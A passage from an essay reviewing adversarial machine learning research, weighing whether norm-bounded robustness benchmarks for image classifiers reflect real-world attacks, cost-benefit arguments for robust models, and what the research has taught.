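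The tricks they found were simple. Attackers had changed the styling of the company's name on 25 of the pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left the name out on 16. The researchers saw little resemblance to gradient-based attacks, but they couldn't rule them out, because nobody can tell for certain from a picture how it was made. The sample is also limited to pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would miss any gradient attack that made the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence.

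Apruzzese and colleagues also describe how Facebook stops spam. The system first checks whether a program is making the post, then whether the account is genuine, then whether the account is behaving unusually. A classifier examines the content only after these checks. A spammer who fails usually can't tell which layer was responsible, so an attack on the classifier alone would achieve little.

Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% ran their experiments on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five tested a real machine-learning system. Someone defending the field can't easily excuse these papers as basic science, because they all passed review at security conferences.

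Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% said that outsiders could both read their model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. The share rose to 34.6% for attacks that do not require seeing inside the model. Only 4.8% allowed outsiders between 100 and 1,000 queries, the range that many published attacks need, while 15.6% allowed fewer than 100 and another 15.6% set no limit.

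The researchers recruited people through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and about a quarter left questions about access unanswered, so the percentages are approximate. The percentages also measure opportunities for attack rather than attacks. The 4.1% may be too low, since 48.1% of the respondents adapt models made by someone else. An attacker who can obtain the original model could prepare perturbations on it that might transfer to the adapted one.

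Attackers therefore usually lack white-box access, but scientists studying their own networks always have it and use gradients to take measurements. The surveys weaken the case for norm-bounded defences as products, but they don't show that experiments on such defences are uninformative.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not build robust models. In their simplest calculation, an ordinary model has accuracy A, the robust one gives up z, and a share p of inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust one is as accurate under attack as it is otherwise. If all errors cost the same, the robust model pays only when

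p × A > z.

If a standard model has 95% accuracy and attacks make up 1% of inputs, then by the earlier break-even rule even the best possible robust model can lose at most 0.95 points of standard accuracy. Real robust models do worse. If a network gives up 5 points of standard accuracy to raise robust accuracy from 0% to 74%, about the best anyone has achieved on CIFAR-10, it breaks even only when norm-bounded attacks make up 5/79, or 6.3%, of inputs.

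The answer changes when attacks are more damaging than ordinary mistakes. Raff and colleagues give the example of a fraudulently obtained loan, which may be impossible to recover. If an error under attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the required share in the CIFAR-10 example falls to about 0.7%. Some companies could therefore benefit, provided their attackers actually stay within the norm ball.

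Raff and colleagues want benchmarks with more realistic attackers, but they treat this as separate from the value of learning what models can and can't do under a "lab" threat model. So even people who advise companies against robust models can accept the basic-science defence. Raff and colleagues do not try to show how much the lab work has taught anyone.

### Have researchers overfitted to the toy problem?

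Florian Tramèr charged in a 2019 talk that researchers had overfitted, meaning that they had learned to win one game, much as an overfitted model learns the peculiarities of its training data. Croce and colleagues report that it had become common to test new attacks on the same two public defences, and that some attacks may have literally overfitted to them.

Measurements by Scionis and colleagues allow a rough test of whether a defence's gains against one norm carry over to others. Eleven of their CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity attacks had some robustness at 8/255. The two weakest had a robust accuracy of about 51%, and the two strongest about 68%. Under L2 with a budget of 0.5, the weaker pair averaged 58% and the stronger pair 70%, so most of the gain carried over. Under L1 with a budget of 12, both pairs averaged about 10%, although a network trained against L1 attacks reached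 52%, which shows that higher L1 robustness was possible.

The charge is therefore partly right. Better scores reflect robustness beyond a single norm and budget, but the failures outside the norm ball also show that they don't reflect robustness in general.

Croce and colleagues reply that norm-bounded robustness has uses beyond security, including transfer learning and interpretation, and that progress on it could improve these. The evidence on representations gives this only limited support, since neither transfer to new tasks nor the recognizability of metamers improved reliably as adversarially trained networks became more robust. Some adversarial training helps with these uses, but that is little reason to pursue the highest robustness score. This objection resembles McCarthy's complaint about breeding fruit flies to race.

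### Is science an excuse for a competition?

A harsher charge is that researchers compete on a benchmark and call it science when someone asks what it is for. Given the founders' motives in 2013 and 2014, the charge is wrong about the first papers, but those motives don't settle it for the thousands that followed. Motives are hard to establish anyway, so it is more useful to ask what readers would still learn from a paper if its score turned out to be wrong.

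*Adversarial Logit Pairing*, by Kannan and colleagues, shows the risk of making a robustness score the main result. After a longer attack wiped out the released model's robustness, little remained of the paper's case for its training penalty. To be informative as science, the paper would have needed to explain what the penalty changes inside a network and to test that explanation in a way that didn't depend on the strength of the attack.

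Ilyas and colleagues reported several things that a leaderboard doesn't record. They stated a hypothesis about the data and tested it against a control for which the hypothesis predicted a different outcome. They mainly measured accuracy on unmodified test images, so a stronger attack could not overturn the measurement.

The two kinds of work can also appear in one paper. Bartoldson and colleagues took first place and explained why nobody is likely to reach 100%. Croce and colleagues used the networks in their ranking to show that robust models are markedly underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their stated probabilities imply. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a training method specifically for diagnosis. TRADES differs from ordinary adversarial training in how it finds perturbations and in the loss it trains on. The new method takes only the first from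 TRADES, so that researchers can separate the effects of the two differences.

So the charge is unfair to the best papers and to some of the benchmarks. It is still plausible for papers that only report a higher score, but nobody has counted papers by motive or content, so their number is unknown.

### Would other research have taught the same things?

Random noise is the alternative to an attack that takes the least computation. *PRBench* compares 13 training methods across 229 networks and seven datasets, and measures how often a network stays correct under random perturbations and under attack. Zhang and colleagues found that in most cases adversarial training did better on both measures than methods designed for random perturbations, with little or no extra overhead. The noise-based methods had higher standard accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test performance.

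This shows that networks learn something from attacks that they don't easily learn from noise. The field's history suggests that researchers did too. Random noise had given little hint of the errors that Szegedy and colleagues found by searching for them, and even Ford and colleagues needed an attack to check what they had predicted from noise.

Natural distribution shift is a stronger alternative. Tests on new photographs and corrupted images also show that networks rely on fragile patterns, and they measure failures that users encounter. But researchers cannot use these tests or image filtering to add such a pattern to any image they choose, which building the mislabelled training sets required.

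Researchers learn different things from deployed systems. In his 2021 talk, Carlini gave ad blocking as an example that met all three of his conditions: new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack by Xiao and others on the step that resizes an image before a classifier receives it. The resized picture shows something different from the original, and the classifier labels the resized picture correctly. Researchers studying norm balls would be unlikely to find this weakness, since the network makes no mistake. But in the experiments on non-robust features, researchers had to retrain networks on altered images and compare them with controls, which an outsider can't do with a company's content filter.
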